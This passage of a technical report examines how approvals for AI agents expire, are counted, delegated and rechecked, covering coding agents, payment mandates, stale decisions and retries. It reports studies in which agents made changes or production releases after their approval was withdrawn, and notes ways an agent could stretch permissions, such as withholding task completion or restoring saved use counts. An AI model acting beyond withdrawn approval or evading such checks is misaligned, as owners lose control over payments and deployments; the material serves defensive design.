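| Session-bound | Matching, open session | 60 | No limit until the session ends |
| Always allow | None | 60 | No limit until somebody removes the rule |
| Capped, five within ten minutes | $u > 0$, starting from 5, and $t_1 \le t < t_2$ | 5 | None |

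Over an eight-hour session, the session-bound approval would cover 2,880 calls.

With any expiry time, the number of calls an agent can make depends on its speed. At 20 calls a second, the agent could make 12,000 calls instead of 60 before the approval expired, while the capped approval would still stop it after five.

"Five within ten minutes" is ambiguous. Here it means five calls in total, after which the agent needs a new decision. A developer could instead implement it as a rate limit of five calls every ten minutes, which would let the agent make 240 calls in eight hours. If the count resets at fixed times, the agent could make five calls just before a reset and five more just after it.

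None of these rules limits which actions the approval covers. If a token contains the action digest of one 500-dollar transfer and allows five uses, the agent can pay the same supplier 2,500 dollars. An owner who wants to pay five suppliers once each needs five single-use digests, or a pattern such as "transfers of up to 500 dollars to suppliers on this list". The pattern takes less effort, but the agent could make all five transfers to one supplier.

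The count is kept per decision, not per token, so a new token must not reset it. The section on retries covers the records that enforce this.

### What counts as a session

"Session" can mean a login, a conversation, a process or a task, and these end at different times. If the owner allows an agent to pay one supplier "for this session", it is unclear when that approval expires.

| Meaning | When it ends | What the approval could also cover |
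|---|---|---|
| Login | The owner signs out, or the login expires | Payments by every agent and in every conversation under that login |
| Conversation | Someone closes or deletes it, if anyone ever does | A payment next month, when someone reopens the conversation |
| Process | The program exits or crashes | Unrelated jobs that the same long-running program handles |
| Task | The system records that the work is finished | Very little, if the task has a clear end |

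Agent toolkits differ here. LangChain saves a paused agent's state under a conversation identifier. In OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's Agents SDK, the longer kind of approval lasts for a "run", which is one execution of an agent, including any other agents it calls. A run is therefore closest to a task.

For payments, tying the approval to a task is usually safest, because the permission ends with the work that needed it. Someone still has to define when the task is finished, and an agent that reports its own completion can keep the session open by not reporting it. A time limit ends the session even if the agent never reports.

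The agent also mustn't choose its own session identifier, because it could then copy the one in the approval. The issuer or the program that runs the agent should assign a random identifier, and the verifier should get it from a source it can authenticate. Operating-system process numbers are a poor choice because the system reuses them. A matching identifier doesn't show that the session is still open, so the verifier needs a separate record of open sessions.

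### Resuming, forking and delegating

An agent that resumes the same task after a crash can reasonably keep its session. It should also keep the same deadline and number of remaining uses, both taken from the verifier's records. If the count is stored in the agent's saved state, restoring an old copy restores spent uses. For example, an agent with a five-use approval makes one call, saves its state with four uses left, then makes three more calls and crashes. Restoring the saved state gives the agent four uses again, so it can make eight calls in all.

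The Agents SDK shows why it matters where an approval is stored. OpenAI explains that approval of a tool for the rest of a run goes into the run's saved state, so it still applies when an application loads that state later. The application may keep the state in a file or a database, and loading the same saved state twice will probably start two runs that both have the approval.

A fork deliberately creates two branches from one history, for example so the agent can try two ways of solving a problem. If an approval has three uses left and each branch gets a copy, the branches can make six calls between them. Each branch should therefore have a new session identifier and start without approvals, unless the owner agreed otherwise. If both branches need the permission, they should draw on one shared count.

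Delegation to a sub-agent follows similar arithmetic. If the parent has $u$ uses left and gives away $k$, with $1 \le k \le u$, then

$$u_{\text{parent}} = u - k, \qquad u_{\text{sub}} = k$$

and the total stays the same. An agent with approval for five transfers that has made one might give two of its remaining four to a sub-agent. The sub-agent's token should name the sub-agent's own key, cover the same payees or fewer, and expire no later than the parent's. If the sub-agent delegates again, it divides its own two uses.

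The parent can safely take back a sub-agent's remaining uses only once the verifier will no longer accept the sub-agent's token. The parent must either wait until the token has expired, allowing for any leeway and clock error, or have the verifier cancel it sooner. Otherwise both agents could act on the same use. If the agents share one count, no uses get stuck with the sub-agent, but a faulty sub-agent could use up the parent's share.

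A session-bound approval has no use count to split between an agent and its sub-agents, so the designer has to decide whether a sub-agent belongs to its parent's session. Treating it as outside the session is the safer default. In the Agents SDK, a person may have to approve the call that starts a nested agent and then separately approve the tools it uses. Both requests appear on the outer run, so the person supervising the main agent also sees what the nested agent is trying to do.

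In the working draft *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested one coding agent and found that a token naming the session and the agent could not be reused in other sessions or by other agents. The token did not stop side effects that its fields do not record.

### What approvals cover in four products

Claude Code and Codex are coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Agents SDK and LangChain are toolkits, so developers can add stricter rules to the applications they build with them. The last column draws mainly on Santos-Grueiro's comparison of what each product rechecks when it runs an approved call.

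| Product | Narrowest approval | Longer approval | Check when the call runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | One action | File edits until the session ends; shell commands in future sessions too | Confirms that an approved file path still leads to the same place |
| Codex | One action | That type of action for the session | Not clear from the documentation |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | One call | The same tool for the rest of the run | Looks up a decision for this call identifier and these arguments |
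| LangChain | One paused call | None from the reviewer, though developers can exempt calls in code | Does not reread the approval policy or outside facts |

None of these checks covers everything a decision depended on. Claude Code's check, for example, concerns file paths and wouldn't detect that an invoice had been closed. The next section is about facts that change after an approval.

When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, a person can answer "Yes" or choose not to be asked again for `npm test *`, which covers the command with any arguments. Anthropic explains that Claude Code saves the second answer as a rule in a settings file and applies it to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. The rule consists of a tool name and an optional pattern, so it can't include an expiry date or a limit on the number of uses. A person can remove the rule while the agent is working, and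 the change takes effect from the agent's next call.

An approval given in the same way for a file edit lasts only until the session ends, so similar-looking answers can produce either a session-bound approval or a standing rule, depending on the tool. Claude Code limits the risk by offering a lasting approval only if the prompt can show everything the approval would allow.

OpenAI says Codex users can approve an action once or approve "that type of action" for the session. An unofficial guide hosted on Mintlify describes the session option as covering identical operations until Codex restarts, and lists a third option that adds a rule for similar commands in later sessions. Permission to repeat an identical command is much narrower than permission for a type of action. Santos-Grueiro found that Codex's documentation also doesn't specify what a one-time approval is tied to.

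According to the Python version of OpenAI's guide, the Agents SDK ties an ordinary approval to one call identifier. A longer-lasting option covers later calls to the same tool, whatever their arguments, so someone who uses it to approve a 500-dollar transfer may also be approving a 5,000-dollar one later in the run. Even an ordinary approval can cover several steps when the agent controls a computer screen, because one request may contain a sequence of actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking.

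LangChain asks for a decision on each paused call, but by default it matches decisions to calls by their order in a list. If an application displays two calls in a different order from the list, a person who approves a harmless report and rejects a transfer could end up blocking the report and allowing the transfer. Santos-Grueiro examined version 1.4.4. Version 1.4.6 added a mode that matches each decision to a call by identifier, and LangChain recommends this mode for new agents.

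The newer mode can still repeat an action. LangChain warns that if an application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers may run while their requests still appear as pending. If the application answers those requests again, the tools run twice. LangChain advises checking the answers first or sending them one at a time. A use count at the payment service would also stop the second payment if both calls used the same approval.

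On resumption, LangChain does repeat an optional test, written by the developer, of whether a call needs review. If the test first returns "yes" and then "no" on resumption, LangChain runs the tool even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, if the test requires review only outside office hours, an agent that pauses at eight in the morning and resumes at ten would run a call that the reviewer had rejected. LangChain therefore requires the test to return the same result for the same call.

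Vendors have had to fix products that acted beyond what was approved. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval, allowlist entry or operator policy failed to cover what the product did. In 12 of them, nothing had changed between the approval and the action. One product ran a command on a different machine from the approved one, and another treated trust in one folder as permission to run automatic commands from a different folder. The advisories show that such errors reached released products, but not how often they affected users.

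A standing rule can be applied through narrow tokens. Under Santos-Grueiro's scheme, the issuer records the rule as a scope that covers the operation's full input, and derives a separate grant for each exact action. The owner sees no prompt, but the verifier still receives permission for one particular call and can apply a use count and an expiry to it.

### Limits in payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has more of these limits than the four products. AP2's *Agent Authorization* distinguishes closed mandates, which authorise one particular transaction, from open mandates, which set conditions for a transaction the agent will choose later. When the user is present, they sign closed mandates for the purchase and the payment. When the user is away, the agent signs the closed mandates and presents them with the open mandates the user approved earlier.

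AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions that an open mandate can contain. These are the ones that limit how much, how often and when:

| Condition | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Agent recurrence | Frequency (for example, monthly) and, optionally, the maximum number of payments |
| Budget | Total spending across repeated payments |
| Amount range | Size of each payment |
| Execution date | Earliest and latest payment dates |

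A mandate can also have an expiry time, though the format doesn't require one. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and requires every open mandate to name the agent's public key. In AP2's example, the open mandate lasts one hour and permits a payment of up to $200 to a single merchant, and the agent then signs a payment of $199.

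AP2's default appears to be one successful purchase per open mandate. After presenting one purchase, the agent must not present another until it receives a rejection. This rule is meant to stop an agent from approving several purchases under the same mandate, but it relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. The agent is also responsible for narrowing the open mandate after a successful purchase. A compromised agent can ignore both duties, so the protection has to come from a count that the payment services keep.

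The recurrence condition does require such a record, since a verifier can't apply it without tracking earlier uses. However, its wording could allow an extra payment, because the test passes if the maximum is greater than or equal to the "current occurrences". If a verifier counts only previous payments, a mandate for 12 payments still passes after the twelfth, and the agent can make a thirteenth. Checking that at least one use remains avoids this.

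A recurrence condition can also specify payments "on demand" without a maximum number. If the mandate has no budget, final payment date or expiry either, it works much like an "always allow" rule for the permitted payments. An amount range would limit each payment but not the total.

Verifiers must reject a mandate if they don't recognise one of its conditions. An older payment service therefore can't ignore a new kind of use limit and process the payment. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the merchant or credential provider can return an error in this situation, which brings the user back to approve the particular transaction.

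The current version does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. Replacing a mandate can reset the spending allowance even when only one agent is involved. Dakota, a payments company that has its own mandate system, explains that customers once had to cancel a mandate and create another to change its limit. Because Dakota recorded spending separately for each mandate, the replacement started with an unspent budget. Dakota now adds a new version to the existing mandate. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a monthly limit of 10,000 and the customer raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left.

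### The cost of asking

With single-use approvals, the agent that makes six calls a minute would prompt its owner 60 times in ten minutes. If the owner takes ten seconds to answer each prompt, that takes up the whole ten minutes. Approvals that cover five calls each reduce this to 12 prompts and two minutes, while a session-bound approval needs one prompt. If every call moves 500 dollars, one approval lets the agent move at most 500 dollars if it is single-use, 2,500 if it covers five calls, and 30,000 in the first ten minutes if it is session-bound.

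*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in Codex. Users previously had to choose between a default mode that required frequent approvals and a Full Access mode that removed this friction but reduced oversight. OpenAI then added a mode in which a separate agent reviews actions that cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex runs. The reviewing agent can answer 60 requests without getting tired, but it can be wrong, and text planted to mislead the first agent might mislead the reviewer too.

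A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading the prompts. An owner who accepts 95 requests out of 100 may be pressing "yes" automatically, or may have an agent that makes only five bad requests. To tell these apart, a developer would need to know how often people refuse bad requests, which they could measure by inserting some with the real tools disconnected.

Restricting an agent's environment reduces the number of approval prompts without giving the agent broad permission to act outside that environment. When OpenAI's Codex runs on a user's computer, the operating system limits what it can touch, typically to the current workspace. Claude Code runs many read-only commands without asking. The remaining prompts are more likely to concern actions that matter. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers to fix the sandbox's boundary first if too many ordinary actions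 need review.

When a standing rule is still worthwhile, how much it permits matters a great deal. OpenAI recommends allowing precise command prefixes such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, rather than `python` or `curl`. A rule that allows any `python` command lets the agent run almost any program. Anthropic similarly warns about the pattern `devbox run *`. Devbox runs other commands, so the pattern also matches commands that start with `devbox run rm`, which delete files.

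Session-bound approval is reasonable for sandbox tests, where a repeated call wastes little more than time. Payments, deletions and public releases usually need a separate decision for each action, but an agent can request several decisions in one prompt. If it has five invoices to pay, the owner can review them on one screen and approve five action digests, each valid for one use within ten minutes. The approvals then cover only transfers that the owner has had a chance to check.

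## Decisions that go out of date before the token expires

Suppose the team lead from the deployment example approves version 7 at 2:00, and the issuer writes a 30-minute token for it. At 2:10, a colleague fixes a security flaw in version 7 and creates version 8. The agent finishes building version 7 at 2:20 and presents the token. The token has ten minutes left, its digest matches the finished program, and nobody has used its nonce. But the lead approved version 7 because it was the newest, and it no longer is. If the agent deploys it, customers get a version with a known flaw.

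An expiry time is a guess about how long a decision's premises, the facts behind it, will hold. The guess can also be too short. If the build takes 35 minutes and the premises still hold, the token expires even though the lead's decision is still sound. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "authorization decay" for permission that goes stale as work proceeds. A call that was acceptable as the first step of a task may not be acceptable as the fiftieth, after the agent has handed work to several other agents.

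This kind of failure is called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may write to a file, and somebody replaces the file with a link to a different one before the program opens it. The gap between check and use is usually a fraction of a second, but it can last for hours with an agent, which may plan, build or wait before it acts. Five of Santos-Grueiro's 17 advisories involved a change between the check and the action.

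A system can reduce the risk of acting on an outdated decision by estimating how long each decision will stay valid, or by notifying the verifier when a premise changes. To eliminate that risk, it has to check the premises again in the same step as the action.

### Estimating how long an approval will hold

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026, preprint) looks at systems that adjust themselves while they run, such as a sensor network that changes its own radio settings. A controller proposes each adjustment, and a language model approves or rejects it. The network keeps changing while the model decides, so an approval that was right for the original readings may be wrong by the time the controller acts on it.

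Their remedy, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, gives each approval its own lifetime. It takes one reading that has a safety limit and divides the distance to that limit by the reading's recent rate of change:

$$h = \min\left(h_{\max},\ \frac{m}{\max(v,\ v_{\min})}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the estimated lifetime in control steps, $m$ is the distance to the limit, and $v$ is the recent average change per step. The cap $h_{\max}$ and the floor $v_{\min}$ stop a reading that has barely moved from producing an almost unlimited lifetime. The shield updates the average at each step, giving the newest change a weight of 0.1:

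$$v_t = 0.1\,|z_t - z_{t-1}| + 0.9\,v_{t-1}$$

where $z_t$ is the reading at step $t$. An approval passes if the reading was on the safe side of the limit and the approval's age is no more than $h$, rounded down. The age counts from the moment the system took the reading, not from the moment the model answered.

In one of the simulators, the limit on packet loss is 0.10. If the reading is 0.06 and has been changing by 0.01 a step, it is 0.04 from the limit, so an approval lasts 4 steps, assuming the cap on its lifetime is higher. If the controller runs every quarter of a second and the approval takes two seconds to arrive, the approval is 8 steps old by then. The shield rejects it, and the system uses a fallback its designers chose beforehand. With a reading of 0.02, the lifetime would be 8 steps and the same approval would pass.

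The shield does not account for the direction of change. If packet loss is falling by 0.01 a step, the lifetime is still 4 steps, even though the network is moving away from the limit. This makes the shield more cautious than necessary.

Shraga and colleagues tested the shield in five simulators. For each method, they took the approvals it let through that were correct when given, and counted how many had become wrong eight steps later.

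| Simulator | What it models | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | Sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| SimTune | Computing resources at the network's edge and in the cloud | 24.7% | 0% |
| mRUBiS | Online marketplace that repairs itself | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Switch | Object detection under changing load | 6.8% | 0% |
| SimDex | Assignment of jobs to workers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

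These figures alone don't show that the shield is useful, because a method that blocked nearly everything could score just as well. A version that considered only the distance to the limit reached 0% in all five simulators. To check whether the shield blocked too much, Shraga and colleagues also compared average reward in DeltaIoT, where a higher reward means better network performance.

| Method in DeltaIoT | Approvals gone wrong | Average reward |
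|---|---|---|
| No freshness check | 24.0% | −960 |
| Freshness-Bounded Shield | 0% | −960 |
| Distance to the limit only | 0% | −1,050 |
| Fixed deadline | Not reported | −1,200 |

The shield removed the outdated approvals without reducing reward, while the fixed deadline did worst. However, the test put the deadline at a disadvantage. Every approval was eight steps old, so a fixed deadline could only accept all of them or none, and the lower reward suggests that it accepted none. A test with varying delays would be fairer. The comparison also covers only one simulator.

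The simulators give a reason to doubt that one token lifetime could suit every system. In DeltaIoT, the correct verdict had changed for nearly half of all proposed actions after one step, and waiting longer made little difference. In mRUBiS, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. These figures include both actions that became acceptable and actions that stopped being acceptable.

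The shield does not guarantee safety, because it relies on a recent average that a sudden change can exceed. If a reading could never change by more than $b$ in a step, an approval would be safe for $K$ steps whenever $Kb \leq m$, but the shield uses the average in place of this unknown worst case. In the packet-loss example, the shield would accept an approval for 4 steps. If the loss then began rising by 0.03 a step, it would go from 0.06 to 0.12 in two steps, and the shield would still pass approvals three or four steps old. The shield also checks only one reading, and an action may depend on others. The fallback needs its own justification, because doing nothing is not always safe.

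The approvals in the main test came from a fixed rule, not from a language model. In a separate check with four language models in DeltaIoT, 11.5% to 36.8% of approvals, depending on the model, were wrong eight steps later. Some of those were probably wrong from the start. Shraga and colleagues have not yet tested the shield with a model's approvals.

### Notifying the verifier of a change

The shield needs a reading that moves towards a limit. There was no such warning before version 8, and there is none when an owner pays an invoice by hand. The first service to detect such a change can notify the verifiers that depend on it.

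The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved standards for such notifications in September 2025. Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, define how services exchange them, and Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define what they can be about. If the firm's payment service wants to know when the login service ends a session, the exchange works like this:

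1. The payment service opens a stream with the login service and lists the types of event it wants.
2. An administrator ends a session. The login service signs a short message, called a security event token, that identifies the session and the type of event. It can also include the time of the change.
3. The login service pushes the message to the payment service, or keeps it until the payment service polls for it.
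4. The payment service checks the signature and decides how to respond.

The framework lets each deployment decide how to respond to an event. One service may refuse every further call from the session, while another only logs the event. An owner who revokes a permission therefore can't assume that every service will stop honouring it.

There is always some delay, because the login service has to create and deliver the message and the payment service has to process it. If the payment service polls every 30 seconds, polling can add up to half a minute, and it is the framework's default delivery method. The sample events in the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile have a signing time 168 seconds after the change. These values are made up, but they show that the format allows for such a delay.

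A revoked token can still pass checks until the notification takes effect or the token expires, whichever comes first. Notifications are therefore most valuable for long-lived permissions. A notification that takes effect after 30 seconds cuts the maximum exposure of an eight-hour session from eight hours to 30 seconds, but it makes no difference for a token with 20 seconds left.

Notifications can also get lost. If the sending service pauses a stream, it should hold the events and deliver them later, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow it to drop some. If it disables the stream, it holds none. A sender may also set a time limit after which it pauses, disables or deletes an inactive stream. On a push stream, only the receiver's calls to the sender's management interface count as activity, so a payment service that receives events for months without calling that interface could lose its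 stream.

Revocations are rare, so a receiver can't easily tell a quiet stream from a broken one. It can request a test message, called a verification event, which must contain a value the receiver chose. A successful test shows that the stream works, but a revocation may still be waiting in the queue, because the test message isn't guaranteed to arrive in order with other events. If the test fails, a payment service should refuse calls or check with the issuer directly until the stream is working again. After an outage, it should also fetch the current state of every session it still trusts, since the sender may have dropped the event that ended one of them.

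These standards fit logins better than individual decisions. Their event types cover matters such as ended sessions, changed passwords and devices that no longer meet a security policy, but none announces a new version of a program. The framework lets services define further event types, and its identifiers can refer to a single JSON Web Token, so a build system could announce version 8 and name the token it affects. However, products that have never worked together may not understand such a message. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft of minimum requirements, requires products to support at least one of three uses: ended sessions, changed credentials or device compliance. To identify the subject of an event, products need only support email addresses and account identifiers. With these, the lead could shut out the agent's whole account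 but not withdraw one approval.

Faster delivery would not eliminate the problem either. If a colleague creates version 8 a tenth of a second before the agent deploys version 7, a notification sent immediately may still arrive too late.

### Checking the premises at commit

The simplest recheck is to have the agent look again before it acts. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes a countermeasure that rewrites the user's request before the agent sees it. The rewritten request is meant to specify a single self-contained action where possible, and otherwise a fresh check of the current state immediately before the action. This shortens the gap, but reading the latest version and deploying are still two operations, and version 8 can appear between them. The countermeasure also depends on the agent following the rewritten request.

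Commit-time authorisation, the scheme that Santos-Grueiro proposes, moves the recheck to the sink, which performs it in the same indivisible operation as the change. For a deployment, the release service would lock the relevant records, check them, replace the live version and release the lock. The section on expiry windows recommended checking the clock at that moment. Commit-time authorisation checks everything the decision depended on. It distinguishes five kinds of evidence:

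| Evidence | What the release service checks for the deployment |
|---|---|
| Grant | The lead's approval is still in force and names this exact deployment |
| Premise | Version 7 is still the newest |
| Dependency | The build and its tests have finished |
| Binding | The program, the target and the operation in the request are the approved ones |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this run of the agent |

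Every action needs a grant and a binding, and the policy for each type of action lists which of the others apply. Different services may hold the evidence, and each signs its own claim. For example, an approval service records the lead's decision, a code repository stores the latest version, and the agent scheduler tracks which runs are still active.

An action may have more than one justification. If the lead and a deputy each approved the deployment and the lead withdraws, the deputy's approval is enough, provided that all its evidence is still current. At least one complete justification must pass every test, and the sink must not build one by combining valid parts of others.

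Santos-Grueiro illustrates the danger with a support ticket. While the ticket is at version 7, someone gives approval 3 for a change to it. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the same change at that version. That person later withdraws approval 4, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

| | Still in force? | Given for the current version, 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
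| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A careless sink asks whether there is an approval in force, and finds approval 3. It asks whether there is a claim that matches version 8, and finds the one that belonged to approval 4. Both claims are genuine and current, so the sink makes the change, although no approval in force covers the ticket as it now stands. The difference is the order of two logical quantifiers. With $J$ for a justification and $s$ for a kind of evidence, the sink must require the first of these conditions and not settle for the second:

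$$\exists J\ \forall s:\ J \text{ passes test } s \qquad\qquad \forall s\ \exists J:\ J \text{ passes test } s$$

To enforce this, each signed claim includes an identifier for the justification it belongs to, and the sink refuses any set with mixed identifiers. When Santos-Grueiro removed this check from a working prototype, the prototype accepted a mixed set, which it refused once the check was restored. The identifiers help only if the services that create the claims assign them correctly. A program that attaches approval 3 to whatever version is current, instead of the version in the approval record, would produce a consistent set of claims for a change that nobody approved. This mixing of evidence has appeared only in cases constructed for the study, and none of the 17 advisories describes it.

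### When two services hold the evidence

A release service can lock its own records, but not those of a separate approval service. Even if it checks that the approval is still in force before deploying, the lead might withdraw the approval between the check and the deployment. Santos-Grueiro tested this with an approval service and a ticket service. Five language models prepared the same kind of change, and the test then altered the approval but not the ticket.

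| What happens to the approval | No check | Check of the ticket's version | Separate recheck of both services | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Applies the change | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Withdrawn before the recheck | Applies | Applies | Refuses | Refuses |
| Withdrawn after the recheck | Applies | Applies | Applies | Refuses |
| Replaced by another valid approval | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |

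Checking the ticket's version is a common safeguard on the web, but it can't detect a withdrawn approval because withdrawing the approval doesn't change the ticket. The separate recheck detects a withdrawal only if it happens before the recheck runs.

The last column uses a reservation, which transfers the approval to the ticket service for a short time:

1. The approval service checks that the justification is complete and valid.
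2. It signs a reservation that contains the exact change, the ticket's version, an expiry time and a nonce.
3. The ticket service checks the reservation against its own records. In the same transaction, it records the nonce as used and makes the change.

By the earlier formula for the acceptance window, with no leeway, the ticket service can use a reservation with lifetime $\tau$ at most

$$\tau + 2\varepsilon$$

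after issue, where $\varepsilon$ is again the largest clock error. A one-second reservation and clocks within 2 seconds of true time give a bound of 5 seconds, so short reservations need well-matched clocks. Santos-Grueiro's two cloud machines differed by an estimated 0.85 milliseconds at most.

Like any lease, a reservation stays valid until it expires, even if somebody withdraws the approval behind it. Suppose the approval service issues a reservation at tick 10 that is valid through tick 12, and the owner withdraws the approval at tick 11. The ticket service will still make the change at tick 12, but will refuse it at tick 13. The refusals in the table don't contradict this, because every withdrawal there came before the approval service issued a reservation. The same delay applies if someone cancels the agent's run after the reservation is issued. A change to the ticket's version takes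 effect at once, because the ticket service checks the version itself. For withdrawal to take effect immediately, the owner needs either reservations that the approval service can cancel or a transaction that covers both services.

A shorter lifetime reduces this delay but causes more honest requests to be refused. When sixteen workers shared one client program on a desktop computer, the typical time between getting a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds. Almost none of their changes succeeded when reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, but nearly 99% succeeded when they lasted one second. On cloud machines, where each worker had its own process, the typical time fell to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of changes succeeded within 100 milliseconds. In both cases the workers were changing different tickets. When sixteen workers tried to change the same ticket, at most one could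 succeed, whatever the lifetime, because the first change gave the ticket a new version.

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's software for selecting a valid justification, added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check. The whole process of checking, reserving and making the change took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond of that on average. CommitGate was compared with a simpler program that used the same reservations, so the added time doesn't include everything needed to check at commit. A firm that now makes no such check would also have to add the reservation and its storage, which took up most of the roughly 50 milliseconds. That total is still short compared with the time a language model needs to choose its next step.

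### What agents do when an approval changes

The check at the sink would matter less if agents reliably noticed that an approval had lapsed. In Santos-Grueiro's main study, five models each worked through 18 tasks, such as updating a ticket, and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of the facts behind it. The agent received no signal, a factual notice, or a tool to check the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task with a change that was no longer authorised, when nothing at the sink prevented it.

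| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests, so its results come from a selected set of tasks.

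The first column partly reflects missing information, since agents without a signal could not discover a withdrawn approval. But in 14 of the 36 runs, an agent could have found the change with the reading tools it already had. GPT still completed 8 of those 14 runs with an unauthorised change, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. This counts against relying on instructions to look again, such as those in *Mind the Gap*, though Santos-Grueiro didn't test that method.

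Notices worked very well for the three stronger models. Most of Qwen's failures in that column came from sending the change together with the preparatory step, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped mainly when a model used it. GPT asked for the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

The agent also needs a chance to act on a notice. LangChain shows the agent the ticket, pauses for a person's approval and then runs the approved call, so the model has no turn between the approval and the action. A further test with the five models changed the ticket or the approval during that pause. LangChain applied all 28 resulting changes without valid authority. With checks added before the tool and at the ticket service, the system refused all 28.

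In this study and the others, no run with a check at the sink produced an unauthorised change. This was guaranteed because the sink and the scoring program applied the same rule. The result shows that the software implements the rule, but not that the rule covers everything an owner cares about.

The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 42 of the protected runs for each model, the agent could have found an authorised way to finish, for example by reading the new version and preparing the change again. GPT did so in 30 of them, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable's provider refused 13 of its 42 runs, and Fable recovered in all of the other 29.

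A more realistic test used OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents. Agents fixed two old bugs in a software library, ran the tests and published the result. In some runs, the approval for the production release was withdrawn after the agent had read it. The agents had instructions to publish to a staging area, which had a separate approval, if this happened.

GPT, Fable and Sonnet each had four runs in which the approval was withdrawn and nothing checked it, and all 12 ended with an unauthorised production release. With the check in place, none did; the agents published to the staging area in 11 runs and stopped in the other. None of them had looked up the approval's status before first trying to publish. The release service also allowed all 12 production releases in which the approval was still in force. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even when nothing changed, so their results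 provide little evidence about withdrawn approvals.

The code in all the unauthorised releases passed its tests, so a team that looked only at test results would have seen nothing wrong. Santos-Grueiro found the same problem in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When the test withdrew permission just before the agent changed a customer's record, four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the official scoring gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

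### Choosing the premises

A check at commit can only test the facts that its policy lists. If the policy for deployments never mentions the newest version, the release service will accept version 7 after version 8 exists. If the policy lists too many facts, harmless changes block legitimate actions. In nine test cases, something unrelated to the action had changed or one of two valid approvals had lapsed. The sink allowed all nine actions when claims were tied to the facts of the particular action, but refused all nine when it used a single counter that moved whenever anything in the service changed.

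Tying an approval to a ticket's version can also be too strict, because every edit creates a new version. In one LangChain case, all five models bundled two approved changes to a ticket into a single message. The first change moved the ticket from version 7 to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval and the protected system refused it. An owner who had approved both changes probably wanted both. GPT and Gemma recovered by rereading the ticket and getting a new approval, while Qwen kept bundling the calls and never completed the second change.

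A designer can avoid some of these refusals by tying the approval to the fields that influenced it instead of to the whole record. For a payment, those might be the invoice's amount, its payee and whether it is still open. The approval would then stay valid after a new comment on the invoice, but not after a manual payment. If two changes belong together, the owner can approve them as one action with one digest, and the sink can apply both in one transaction.

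## Retries and reissued tokens

When the agent in the transfer example didn't receive an acknowledgement, it obtained a second single-use token, and the supplier received 1,000 dollars instead of 500. The agent used each token once, but the system carried out one approval from the owner twice, which is semantic replay. A replay cache can't detect this because the second token has a new nonce. Checking that the invoice is still open would catch the second payment only if the first had already closed the invoice, and some payments have no invoice.

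### The unknown outcome of a remote call

In a remote procedure call, a program on one computer runs a procedure on another as though it were local. Birrell and Nelson built such a system at Xerox and described it in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984). If a call in their system returns a result, the procedure has run exactly once. If it ends in an error, the procedure has run either once or not at all, and the caller doesn't learn which.

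Their system did prevent resent packets from running a call twice. Each call carried an identifier made up of the calling machine, the process and a sequence number, and the receiving machine kept a table of the last number from each process. If a packet got lost, the sender resent it with the same identifier, and the receiver discarded any copy whose number wasn't higher than the one in its table. But if the system gave up and reported an error, the program might make the call again. That call got a new number, so the receiver ran it. Similarly, if an agent asks for a second token to retry an action, the token's new nonce makes the receiver treat the retry as a new request.

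### Checking before retrying

The agent could look through the account's recent payments before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how well this works. In this preprint, nine models billed customers, sent emails and deployed software through simulated services that kept a hidden record of every effect. Across 25,930 runs, the test environment injected faults and counted the duplicates. In the main experiment, the instructions told the agents to perform every action exactly once. These are the results for the six strongest models:

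| Fault | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the acknowledgement got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The action took effect, but the service reported a server error | Error | 8% |
| The request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

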